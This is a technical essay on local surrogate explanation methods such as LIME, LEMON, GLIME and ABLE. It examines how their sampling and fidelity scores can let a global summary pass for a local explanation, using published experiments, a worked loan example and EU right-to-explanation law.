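On the credit data, default LIME put two nearby clients from different classes in the right order only about two thirds of the time. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, so its ranking was probably no better than chance for some clients. Local Surrogate's scores varied less than LIME's on every dataset.

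Tuning the kernel almost closed the gap on the half-moons, but closed at most a fifth of it on the other datasets. This fits the earlier calculations about dimension, since the other datasets have many more features and so fewer samples near each instance. On tennis, LIME-K did slightly worse than default LIME despite the tuning, which is odd, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.13.

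The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Local Surrogate samples from a small region and centres that region on the decision boundary, whereas LIME does neither. Laugel and colleagues didn't test a method that sampled from a small ball around the instance itself, so the table can't show how much each change matters. Poyiadzi and colleagues did change the radius alone, in the experiment where a coefficient changed sign. Second, the score may favour Local Surrogate. An AUC can be computed only if the ball contains both classes, so it mostly reflects instances close to a boundary, which is where Local Surrogate takes its samples. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a small ball may miss the boundary altogether.

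### Did switching off the bins cause the result?

Sokol and colleagues object that Laugel and colleagues ran LIME with binning turned off. They argue that this compromised the algorithm, made the methods incomparable and meant that the improvements did not apply to more general cases.

Laugel and colleagues almost certainly turned off binning for the half-moons pictures, although binning is the default and they say they used default parameters unless they mention otherwise. The lines in the pictures are straight and sloping, which a binned surrogate could not produce. With two features, it receives only two binary inputs, so it has at most four different outputs and its boundary can only follow the edges of the bins.

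The objection means that the "LIME" column in the table does not describe the package as most people use it. It does not affect the narrower finding that weighting a global sample by distance often fails to produce a good local surrogate. Sokol and colleagues themselves say that the locality of LIME without bins depends on the kernel and on normally distributed samples whose spread comes from the whole dataset. When they fitted such a surrogate for one point in their half-moons data, it misclassified part of a nearby cluster. They recommend a decision tree surrogate for such data.

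Running the same test with binning on would be inconclusive, because a binned surrogate gives the same output for all points in the instance's own bins. If the test ball lies inside those bins, the surrogate can't rank the points, and its AUC is 0.5 regardless of how the model behaves.

A better test is whether binned LIME names the right features, as in the experiment by Amoukou and Brunel mentioned earlier. They used the package with its default parameters on three artificial models in which a switch decides which features are active. The simplest adds either x₁ and x₂ or x₃ and x₄. Another adds curved functions of three features, and the last adds products of pairs of features, with two switches. They counted how many of the locally active features appeared at the top of each explanation, leaving out the switches:

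| Model | LIME | Same global ranking for everyone | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 2 of 5 features active | 53% | 50% | 40% |
| Curves, 3 of 9 active | 43% | 50% | 33% |
| Products, 4 of 8 active | 44% | 50% | 50% |

The random scores equal the share of features that are active. LIME did no better than a global method on two of the models and barely better on the other. In the model with products, as in the jacket example, every main effect is zero, so LIME's coefficients are mostly noise.

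The local features could be found. Amoukou and Brunel's own method found 97%, 86% and 67% of them by grouping cases whose predictions depend on the same features and then measuring importance within each group.

This experiment is also close to a direct test of uniform sampling. The features are uniform between −1 and 1, so the quartile bins have equal widths and LIME's perturbations spread almost evenly over the whole space. The bins therefore don't help LIME here. However, Amoukou and Brunel built these models so that the active features change abruptly, and in real models they may change more gradually.

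### Different features in every leaf

Zhang and colleagues had used a similar design in 2019. They generated data with eight features, numbered 0 to 7, and divided the space into six regions, or leaves, with a known decision tree that splits on features 0, 1 and 2. In each leaf, a different set of three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on these data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each leaf and recorded the three features it selected each time.

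LIME mostly selected the features that the tree uses for splitting. In leaves 3, 4 and 5, these hid the features that determine the class there. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result for leaves 3 and 4 with gradient boosting, another method that combines many trees.

When the sampling distribution for the point in leaf 5 was then made ten times narrower, LIME recovered the true local features (5, 6 and 7) with both models. It no longer selected feature 0 with the random forest, but some signal from feature 0 remained with gradient boosting.

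The size of the change helps explain why it worked. A uniform feature's standard deviation is about 29% of its range, so normal samples with that spread regularly cross from one leaf to another. The model's output changes at these crossings, and the surrogate attributes this to the splitting features. At a tenth of that spread, about 3% of the range, most samples stay in the same leaf unless the point being explained is near the leaf's edge.

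Narrowing the sample can help in this way only if the sample is centred on the instance, as Zhang and colleagues say theirs is. Their result therefore supports the weaker form of the argument, in which the samples are centred on the instance but spread too widely.

The "true" features are those that generated the data, but LIME explains the trained forest, which may have learned something else. The forest had evidently learned the local features in leaf 5, since LIME recovered them from the narrow sample, but nobody checked whether it had done so in leaves 3 and 4. The paper's description of the data also can't be quite right. It puts all inputs between 0 and 1 and assigns class 1 whenever the sum of the active features is at least zero, which would put every point in class 1. The inputs were probably centred on zero, because the paper's four-feature version divides them by quadrant. Amoukou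 and Brunel avoided any mismatch between the true features and the model's by applying LIME directly to the formulas they had written.

### When every explanation agrees

Zhang and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels. They then ran LIME 50 times on the forest's output for each of two defendants whom COMPAS had labelled high risk. LIME consistently selected the same five features for both: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age.

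They considered these explanations trustworthy because the selected features varied little from run to run and were the same for both defendants. But a global surrogate would pass both tests whether or not the features matter in a particular case, because its coefficients barely change between runs or defendants.

The explanations could also agree because the forest relied on the same features for both defendants, who were both high risk. Repeating the explanations with a sample ten times narrower, as for leaf 5, would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this for COMPAS.

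How much this matters depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues used the explanations to argue that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features, and that someone should investigate its fairness. Whether COMPAS uses these features is a question about the whole model, which a global surrogate can help answer, at least for the forest that imitates COMPAS. But two matching lists of features don't tell a defendant whether race raised her own score, because that requires a local explanation.

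Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a text classifier that sorted messages into electronics and cryptography. LIME always picked relevant words, such as "crypto", for one message but picked uninformative ones for another, which they took as a sign that the model's credibility varied. Yet explanations of two messages have to differ if the messages contain different words. The classifier may also have really used the uninformative words. It was a naive Bayes model, which essentially adds up a learned weight for each word, so they could have checked this by comparing LIME's words with those weights.

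*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) scores explanation methods partly on *regularity*, the average similarity between the explanation of a case and those of its nearest neighbours. A line fitted to one fixed uniform sample would get exactly 1, the highest possible score, because every case would have the same coefficients. In the parabola example, the line would get this score even though its slope has the wrong sign for every x below zero. The paper also measures fidelity to the model near each instance, which could expose such a line, and presents the measures as complementary. A high regularity score alone doesn't show whether the model behaves similarly across neighbouring cases or the explanation ignores the case.

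### Newer tests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use more datasets, but their models are still modest. The largest are forests of 200 trees and neural networks with three hidden layers, and all the data are tabular. The studies leave open whether the same effect appears in large image or language models, especially as LIME samples images and text differently.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* also reports a test on census records. For each of 250 people, it compares two linear surrogates for a random forest. One uses rows resampled from the 150 most similar people in the training data, and the other uses LIME's own sampler with binning turned off. It tests both on the 50 most similar people in data that neither surrogate had seen.

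| Measure | Local rows | LIME's sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on similar people | 0.0064 | 0.0172 |
| Average error for the person herself | 0.043 | 0.089 |

For 90% of people, the two surrogates differed on the most important feature. Two local samples from the same pool differed for only 8%, so random variation explains little of this difference. LIME's sampler had the larger error in all ten splits of the data.

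LIME's samples differ from the local rows in their centre, spread and combinations of features, so *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* does not attribute the result to a single cause. Unrealistic combinations seem a weak candidate, because shuffling each feature separately among the local rows, which breaks the links between features, left the error at about 0.0066. This suggests that the centre and spread are responsible, although shuffling values among similar people can't produce combinations as strange as those in a global sample.

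*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) compares LIME with LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate but samples directly from a ball around the instance. Across five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, LEMON had the smaller error in all 90 combinations, by 47% on average.

That average overstates the evidence for this argument, because Shrestha and colleagues also scored the methods on very wide neighbourhoods. The wine data has 13 features, and the kernel width there is 4. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, as it does after LIME's scaling, the test points are typically about 14 units from the instance, while LIME's samples are about 5 units away before weighting. LIME does badly there because the test points extend far beyond its samples, which is the reverse of global behaviour hiding local behaviour.

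The results at narrow widths are more relevant. At a width of 0.3, LIME's error for a neural network on the wine data was 0.101, compared with 0.040 for LEMON. This is consistent with LIME-K failing on most of Laugel and colleagues' datasets, since a narrow kernel can't make up for missing samples.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that sampling is only part of the problem, because a straight line can't follow a curved boundary even within a small region. For a random forest on diabetes data, again at a width of 0.3, the error fell from 0.141 with LIME to 0.053 with LEMON, and to 0.023 with a nonlinear surrogate. In this case, about three quarters of the total improvement came with the change in sampling.

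*Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), reports a test that includes strictly uniform sampling. They turned every feature into yes-or-no statements and flipped each one at random. Flipping with probability ½ samples uniformly from all possible inputs, and lower probabilities keep the sample closer to the instance. They varied this probability on four datasets, using neural networks as the models and ten instances per dataset.

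Their measure of error is how much the model's output for the instance differs from its outputs for the inputs to which the surrogate gives the same output as the instance. Replacing a uniform sample with one that flips about one statement in seven cut this error to about a third on census data. The error fell by a factor of 1.7 on two other datasets, about house prices and students' grades.

The exception was COMPAS, where more local sampling brought no such steady improvement. Koriche and colleagues suggest that the network had little local structure to find, because it predicted the real outcomes poorly. This doesn't follow, since an inaccurate model can still behave very differently from one case to the next. If models of COMPAS data do behave much the same everywhere, the matching explanations that Zhang and colleagues found could be correct for both defendants. But the two teams trained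 different models, so the result for one is only weak evidence about the other.

Even the improvements on the other three datasets don't show that uniform samples give worse local explanations, because Koriche and colleagues scored each surrogate on the same distribution they used to fit it. The model tends to give similar outputs for inputs close to the instance, so local sampling could lower the error without improving the surrogate. A direct test would fit one surrogate to a uniform sample and another to a local sample, then score both on fresh inputs near the instance.

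## How a global summary passes for a local explanation

Koriche and colleagues scored their surrogates on the same distribution they had used to fit them. This makes a global summary easy to mistake for a local explanation. If the samples come from all over the feature space, a high score only means that the surrogate fits well on average across that space, but it looks the same as a high score for a good local fit.

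The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error) / (variance of the model's outputs)

A perfect surrogate scores 1. A surrogate that does no better than always giving the average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table scores g(x) = x + 0.5, the global line for the parabola f(x) = x², on wide and narrow intervals:

| Test inputs | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
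| −1 to 2 (the whole range) | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.45 | −4.1 |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | 0.16 | −6.4 |
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 0.08 | −22 |

An analyst who sampled the whole range would report an R² of 0.625 for every instance, including x = −0.5, where the line slopes the wrong way. Close to that instance, the line's error is 23 times that of a constant. Testing on fresh samples from the whole range wouldn't reveal this problem, because a line has only two coefficients and hardly overfits 5,000 samples, so it would score about 0.625 again.

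The raw error does not reveal the problem here either. It is the same between −1 and 0 as on the whole range, and it is smaller near the instance because the line happens to cross the parabola at about −0.37. But R² can also mislead, because the model's output barely varies in a very small neighbourhood, so even a tiny error is large by comparison. A line with the correct slope of −1 that is 0.01 too low at the instance has an R² of 0.94 within 0.1 of it, and about −2 within 0.01. Analysts therefore need to check both the raw error and R².

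### What published scores measure

The LIME package returns a score of this kind with each explanation, the weighted R² on the perturbations used for fitting. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) explains models that detect faults in power systems and predict how much energy buildings use. It defines LIME's fidelity as this weighted R² and states that a high value means the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well.

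That conclusion depends on the kernel. Nanduri and colleagues take replacement values from the training distribution, so their perturbations spread as widely as the data. They say that distant samples get almost no weight, but they don't give the bandwidth. With the package's default bins and bandwidth, even the farthest perturbation has a weight of about 0.41.

They also treat close agreement between ten repeated LIME runs as a sign of a good local approximation. But the global line for the parabola would score about 0.99 out of 1 on their stability measure, because its slope hardly changes between samples of 5,000.

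They report no fidelity values for LIME. Their near-perfect values, 1.00 for the fault-detection neural network and 0.998 for the one that predicts energy use, are for SHAP. They calculate these values by checking whether the average output plus the Shapley values equals the prediction. Shapley values pass this check by design, but so would any other numbers with the right total, even if the whole total were assigned to a feature picked at random. The parabola's Shapley values would also score 1, although they are the same at −0.5 and 0.5, where the slopes have opposite signs.

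In the final step, a language model turns the results into five bullet points for non-technical readers. It receives the type of model, the prediction, the top features, the direction of their influence, and the fidelity and stability scores, but not the sampling distribution or the bandwidth. An engineer who reads the bullet points may learn that the explanation is reliable without learning which inputs this applies to.

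Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also treat high fidelity on perturbations around an instance as a sign that a local explanation is trustworthy. This is reasonable if the perturbations stay close to the instance.

The methods' names add to the confusion, since the L in LIME stands for "local". Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate ten explanation methods against legal duties, including whether each method works at the required scope, local or global. They class LIME as local, but note that it is sensitive to the choice of neighbourhood. Checking the method's type can't detect that a particular LIME explanation is mostly global, because that depends on the settings. They give LIME only 2 out of 5 on each of their three measures of faithfulness, but these scores are expert judgements of the method in general.

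### An average that hides the centre

Christopher Burger measured how much a good average can hide in the half-moons experiment from *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Burger trained a neural network on 2,000 points and chose 50 places where it was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each place, Burger drew 3,000 perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on both features, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions. A further 4,500 perturbations from the same distribution served as the test:

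| Distance from the instance | Share of test samples | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

As in the earlier formula for regional errors, each region counts in proportion to its share of the samples:

overall error = 0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.054

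The region nearest the instance has the largest error but contributes less than a tenth of the total. A surrogate that matched the network perfectly within 0.3 of the instance would lower the overall error only from 0.054 to 0.049. With ten features instead of two, about 1.5 in a billion samples would fall that close, so the surrogate's fit there would have almost no effect on the overall error.

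The surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average at the instances themselves. All 50 of these were on the decision boundary, so the gap between near and far may be smaller for other instances.

The skill score compares the surrogate with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (reference's error)

Burger's reference is a constant, the network's average output over the samples used for fitting. R² uses the same calculation, but its reference is the average output over the test samples. For the parabola, the average output over the whole range is 1, far from the outputs near x = −0.5. With that constant as the reference, the global line has a skill of 0.86 within 0.1 of the instance, but its R² there is −22. A test on nearby inputs can therefore produce a misleadingly high score if the reference comes from the wide sample.

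Even a fair local score doesn't guarantee the right ranking of features. In the census experiment, shuffling left the error almost unchanged but gave 20% of the people a different top-ranked feature. When Burger only redrew the sample, the top-ranked feature changed for 8%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* concludes that two surrogates can match a model about equally well while giving features different coefficients, and that neither is automatically wrong.

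### A loan model with an exception

An invented loan model shows how a well-scoring explanation can be wrong for one person. It uses income, debt and tenure, which is how long the applicant has been a customer. Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. The model has two rules:

- If tenure is below 0.1, it approves the loan if debt is below 0.3, whatever the income.
- Otherwise, it approves the loan if income is above 0.5, whatever the debt.

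Moving income from below 0.5 to above it changes the decision only for the 90% of applicants with longer tenure, so income has a global effect of 0.9. Moving debt below 0.3 changes the decision only for the other 10%, so debt has an effect of 0.1. Tenure has an effect of 0.2, because the model approves 30% of applicants with shorter tenure and 50% of those with longer tenure.

These effects are also the coefficients of the best linear surrogate built on the three cut-offs. This surrogate explains 83% of the variation in the model's decisions. If an output above 0.5 counts as approval, its decision matches the model's for 95% of applicants.

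Now take an applicant with an income of 0.4, a debt of 0.32 and a tenure of 0.05. The model rejects her, and so does the surrogate. The table shows what happens if she changes one thing:

| Change | Model's decision | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | −0.18 |
| Income rises to 0.9 | Reject | 0.72 |
| Debt falls to 0.28 | Approve | −0.08 |

The surrogate is wrong about both changes. A local surrogate, fitted to samples within 0.05 of her values on each feature, would have coefficients of zero for income and tenure and a clearly negative coefficient for debt.

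LIME's default settings would not solve this. The next table shows what LIME would give her and another applicant who has a tenure of 0.6 but is otherwise identical. It assumes a large sample and uses the default bins and weights:

| | Tenure 0.05 | Tenure 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Income coefficient | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Debt coefficient | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Tenure coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Weighted R² | 0.31 | 0.33 |
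| What would get the loan approved | Less debt | More income |

The two explanations have nearly the same coefficients and the same score, but the second applicant's is right about income and the first applicant's is wrong. An R² of about 0.3 might make a careful analyst suspicious, but it gives no reason to trust one more than the other.

### Who gets hurt

The applicant with the short tenure would probably try to earn more, which would not get her the loan, although paying off a little debt would. The explanation could also lead her to check the wrong records. If the bank had overstated her debt, she would have good grounds to contest the decision, but she is more likely to check her payslips if she believes income was the problem.

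A developer could miss a fault. Suppose the rule for new customers is a mistake that the model learned from a handful of unusual cases. If new customers complain, the developer will find income at the top of each of their explanations, as most people would expect from a sensible credit model. Comparing the surrogate's output with the model's would expose the problem for only half of the new customers. For the rest, including this applicant, the surrogate and the model give the same decision for different reasons. A global summary is better at revealing faults that affect most predictions, such as a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves.

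An auditor looking for unequal treatment faces a different problem. New customers face a different rule, which could matter a great deal if many recent immigrants are new customers. But if the bank uses one global surrogate, every applicant's explanation has the same coefficients, so the bank appears to apply the same criteria to everyone. The auditor could infer from the tenure coefficient of 0.2 that new customers do worse on average, but not that the model ignores their income.

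Opposite effects can also completely hide unequal treatment. Suppose another model lowers the scores of applicants over 60 by 0.1 at half of the bank's branches and raises them by 0.1 at the other half. If each half has the same number of applicants, the global effect of age is zero, although age changes the score of every applicant over 60. An auditor could correctly conclude from a global summary that older applicants don't score lower overall, but the summary wouldn't help a 65-year-old find out whether age counted against him.

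### What EU law requires

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, and a global summary would probably not satisfy it in a case like the loan applicant's. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a woman lost a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data equal weight, and sent her a score that implied very good credit. The court held that, for fully automated decisions, data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the result. A complex formula is not enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be. The global surrogate gives the loan applicant the wrong answer to that question. The EU's AI Act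 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the court's reasoning should apply to this right too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves that date alone. But the regulation postpones the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so people may not be able to use the right before then. Neither the judgment nor Article 86 mentions surrogates, and a global summary might be acceptable if the model treats the applicant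 in the same way as everyone else.

### What an honest report would state

A reader can tell which question the coefficients answer only if the report describes how the analyst obtained and tested them. It should include at least:

- **The sampling distribution.** This means its type, centre and spread, and whether the analyst used bins. "Samples around the instance" is too vague, as the LIME package's own introduction shows.
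- **The bandwidth, along with the distance measure.** The bandwidth means little without the distance measure, as GLIME's image experiments showed. Most readers would find it more useful to know how many features differ from the instance in a typical sample after weighting.
- **Fidelity at several distances from the instance.** The analyst should measure this on fresh samples and state how many there are at each distance and what the score's reference is.

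For the loan applicant, the fidelity figures for the global surrogate would look like this:

| Test inputs | Agreement with the model's decisions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feature space | 95% | 0.83 |
| Within 0.2 of her values on every feature | 81% | 0.11 |
| Within 0.05 of her values on every feature | 70% | −0.77 |

The last row shows that the explanation shouldn't guide her next step, even though the first row alone would make it look excellent. The last row also shows why simple agreement can overstate how well the surrogate explains the model. The surrogate rejects everyone within 0.05 of her, and agrees with the model 70% of the time only because the model rejects most of them too.

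Shrestha and colleagues already report part of this, scoring surrogates on 50,000 synthetic samples within a specified radius of the instance. These samples are easy to draw because the test needs only the model's outputs, not real-world outcomes. The main extra work is querying the model on them.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* recommends deciding which inputs the explanation is for before testing it, then scoring it both near the instance and across the neighbourhood. It also recommends checking for impossible inputs. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features in the census data, about 73% of the resulting rows broke physical limits, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. With a different set of six features, LIME's own sampler broke the limits in only 0.2% of rows, so analysts need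 to check each dataset.

Burger advises against combining these checks into one score, because their relative importance depends on how people will use the explanation. For the same reason, no single error threshold suits every use. An analyst who has only a global surrogate can still report it honestly by calling it a summary of the whole model. The bank could tell the loan applicant that income matters most across all applicants, but that it has not checked whether this is true for her.

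## Ways to sample locally and what they cost

To explain the applicant's own case, the bank has to query its model on applicants near her. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, using different definitions of "near". It can mean a small change to her figures, a real person who resembles her, an invented person who could plausibly exist, or the closest point at which the decision changes.

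### Noise around the instance

The most direct method adds small random changes to the instance. Tan and colleagues do this in three further versions of GLIME:

1. Draw a random number for each feature. It can come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and longer tails) or a uniform distribution between −σ and σ.
2. Add these numbers to the instance.
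3. Run f on the results and fit a linear surrogate that counts every sample equally.

Unlike LIME, these versions need no reference image, so the samples lie on all sides of the photograph.

With 2,048 samples per photograph, GLIME had a higher R² than LIME at every σ tested, for both ResNet18 and a newer type of image classifier. LIME's R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. Part of this gap comes from the unusually narrow kernel that Tan and colleagues gave LIME. Each method's R² also seems to be calculated on its own samples, and a straight line usually fits a small neighbourhood better than a large one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse LIME's surrogates would fit the model on the same nearby inputs.

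Tan and colleagues then scored GLIME's surrogates on fresh samples from balls of different sizes. The fit tended to be best at a radius larger than σ, and the best radius depended on the type of noise. Geometry probably explains much of this, since noise with standard deviation σ on each of d features moves a sample by about σ√d in total. With 20 features, that distance is about 4.5σ, and practically no samples land within σ of the instance. An analyst who wants to explain a 20-feature model within a radius of 1 could therefore start with a σ of about 0.22.

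Ten participants also preferred GLIME's explanations to LIME's. They rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, giving GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, giving GLIME 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings don't measure how faithful the explanations are, since an explanation can match people's intuition and still misdescribe the model.

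*s-LIME* (2022) keeps LIME's image patches but dims them instead of hiding them. It multiplies each patch's brightness by a random factor between 1 − σ and 1. For the earlier picture with patches of brightness 0.8 and 0.4, a σ of 0.2 puts the first patch between 0.64 and 0.8 and the second between 0.32 and 0.4. The samples get closer to the original picture as σ shrinks, but they are never brighter than it. This method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly removed.

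### Draws from a ball

LEMON, the method that had smaller errors than LIME in the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, sets a strict limit on distance. It picks a random direction, picks a distance up to a maximum radius R, and queries the model at that distance from the instance. To fill the ball evenly, it uses

distance = R · u^(1/n)

where n is the number of features and u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The formula favours long distances because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface when there are many features. With ten features, half of the samples lie in the outer 7% of the radius, and only one in 1,024 lies within half the radius. LEMON therefore excludes distant inputs but still rarely tests the instance's immediate surroundings.

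LEMON can also sample distances according to LIME's kernel. Its samples are then almost the same as GLIME's normal noise, apart from the cut-off at R.

Shrestha and colleagues reduced LEMON's error by a further 32% on average by replacing the straight line with a surrogate made of connected straight pieces, but this surrogate is harder to summarise. For f(x) = |x| in a neighbourhood that includes zero, it would use the pieces max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with a coefficient of 1. Shrestha and colleagues combine such coefficients into one figure per feature, which would be the same at −0.1 and 0.1 although the slope is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second.

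### Real and realistic neighbours

The bank could use real people who resemble the applicant instead of changing her figures. Burger did this in the census experiment from *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, and the surrogates had much smaller errors than LIME's. A check for unusual records flagged 4% of these local rows, 36% of LIME's samples, and 10% of real people who were not used to build either sample.

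DLIME, an earlier method, sorts the training data into clusters and fits a linear surrogate to the cluster that matches the instance. It uses no random sampling, so repeated runs give identical results. But according to Tan and colleagues, the surrogate depends only on the cluster, so every instance in a cluster gets the same explanation. They warn that the surrogate may be a poor local approximation.

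Real records have other drawbacks. The analyst needs access to the data, and an unusual applicant may have no close neighbours. The records also show little about changes that real people rarely make. If savings always rise with income among similar applicants, a surrogate fitted to them can't separate the two effects.

A learned generator can supply more neighbours than the data contains. Knab and colleagues list several variants of LIME that learn the data's distribution and sample from it. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To explain an instance, it gives the generator that instance's categories, such as occupation or marital status. This makes the generated people more similar to the instance in those categories, but their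 ages and incomes can still vary as widely as those of anyone in the same categories. With purely numerical data, this kind of conditioning would add no locality.

Yasui and Sato (2025), in *Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME by Replacing Only the Sampling*, replace LIME's sampling with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records into a short code and rebuild them, given some extra information about each. They leave the rest of LIME unchanged and report better local fidelity and interpretability than existing methods. Their method's stability and running time are good, but not as good as those of methods designed for stability or speed.

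A generator is a complicated model that can make mistakes. For example, if it rarely produces new customers, a surrogate fitted to its samples could miss the bank's special rule for them.

It is also unclear how much it helps to make the samples realistic. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* tested this on half-moons data by starting with uniform samples within 0.2 of each instance and gradually reshaping them to follow the data. The more closely the samples followed the data, the more the surrogate resembled one fitted to real data. The paper concedes that this may seem "somewhat trivial", and it doesn't show that the surrogate matched the model any better.

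### Pairs that bracket the decision boundary

For someone who wants to change a decision, the most relevant inputs may be those where the decision changes. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, search for such inputs with *adversarial attacks*, methods that look for the smallest change that makes a classifier switch class:

1. Create 150 starting points by adding noise to the instance, with a maximum distance of 0.2.
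2. From each starting point, run an attack until the model's decision changes.
3. From the new point, run a second attack until the decision changes back.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 150 resulting pairs, each of which has one point on either side of the boundary.

For the rejected applicant with a debt of 0.32, the nearest boundary is at a debt of 0.3. The pairs should therefore lie on either side of that value, and the surrogate should rank debt as the most important feature.

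Khadka and colleagues tested this on six tabular datasets with three kinds of neural network. ABLE's average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the attack, compared with 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME. ABLE scored best in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. However, they scored each method on points drawn by its own sampler, so ABLE's test inputs came from a smaller region than LIME's. The version of GLIME they describe builds LIME's weights into the sampling and approaches the same surrogate as LIME, which helps explain why the two tied.

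ABLE's advantage in stability was small. After a slight change to the instance, the overlap between the top five features averaged 0.90 to 0.93 for ABLE, 0.90 for GLIME and 0.88 for LIME.

Three of the four attacks use the model's gradients, so they don't work on a true black box or on a decision tree, whose gradients are zero. The fourth, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's outputs, but it had the lowest average R², 0.83, and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME. Khadka and colleagues report 300 queries for the fastest gradient attack, compared with the 5,000 typical of LIME, but they include only the points used to fit the surrogate. ABLE also has to query the model at the 150 starting points and compute the gradients.

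ABLE and Local Surrogate, a method from Laugel and colleagues, both explain the model near its decision boundary, which may be far from the instance. If the model rejects an applicant by a wide margin, the surrogate describes how the model treats people quite unlike her, and may give little information about how her own score responds to small changes.

### When the neighbourhood is too small

ABLE searches for the boundary because a sample of small perturbations may not reach it. If every sampled applicant is rejected, a surrogate fitted to the decisions has coefficients of zero, because the decisions are all the same. Those coefficients are correct for such small changes but don't help someone who wants a loan.

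Reducing the noise leads to a known limit. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified LIME that adds normal noise to the instance and uses no bins, weights or penalty. With unlimited samples and a smooth model, its coefficients equal the average gradient of f over the noisy inputs. SmoothGrad, a popular method for explaining neural networks, calculates the same average directly. For one feature,

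slope of the surrogate = Cov(a, f(a)) / σ² = E[f′(a)]

where a is the instance plus noise and f′ is the slope of f. The first equality is ordinary regression, and the second is a property of the normal distribution known as Stein's lemma. As σ shrinks, the noisy inputs close in on the instance, and the average becomes the gradient there.

People don't always want to know the gradient. For the earlier function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), noise with a σ of 0.01 gives the surrogate a slope of almost exactly 1 everywhere, because the ripples cancel out. With a σ of 0.0001, the surrogate follows the ripples, and its slope ranges from about −9 to 11.

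The problem is more serious for decision trees and random forests, whose output is constant except where it jumps. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere. A surrogate fitted to noisy samples can still have a non-zero slope, because each jump contributes its height multiplied by the density of the noise at that point. Take the bank's model with the cut-off at 20,000, and an applicant who earns 25,000 and scores 0.3, as she would at any income above the cut-off. Below it she would score 0. The table shows how her income coefficient depends on the noise, ignoring the fact that incomes can't be negative:

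| Standard deviation of the noise | Change in score per extra 10,000 of income |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.106 |
| 5,000 | 0.145 |
| 2,500 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.000004 |

The coefficient is largest when the standard deviation of the noise equals the distance to the cut-off, 5,000. With much less noise, the analyst would conclude that income doesn't affect the score of someone who would lose all of it if she earned 5,001 less. A large forest has many small jumps instead of one big one, so moderate noise usually crosses some of them, but very small noise still gives a coefficient of zero.

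Agarwal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the explanation can differ between two nearby instances. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by the noise level σ, so halving σ doubles the limit. The proof doesn't cover trees, because their outputs jump and the gradient has no finite maximum.

In theory, many more samples may be needed as the noise level σ approaches zero, but in the experiments less noise led to faster convergence. The theorem covers any model with bounded outputs, including discontinuous ones, but a smooth model is nearly linear in a small neighbourhood, so a linear model fits it closely with few samples.

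### Impossible inputs

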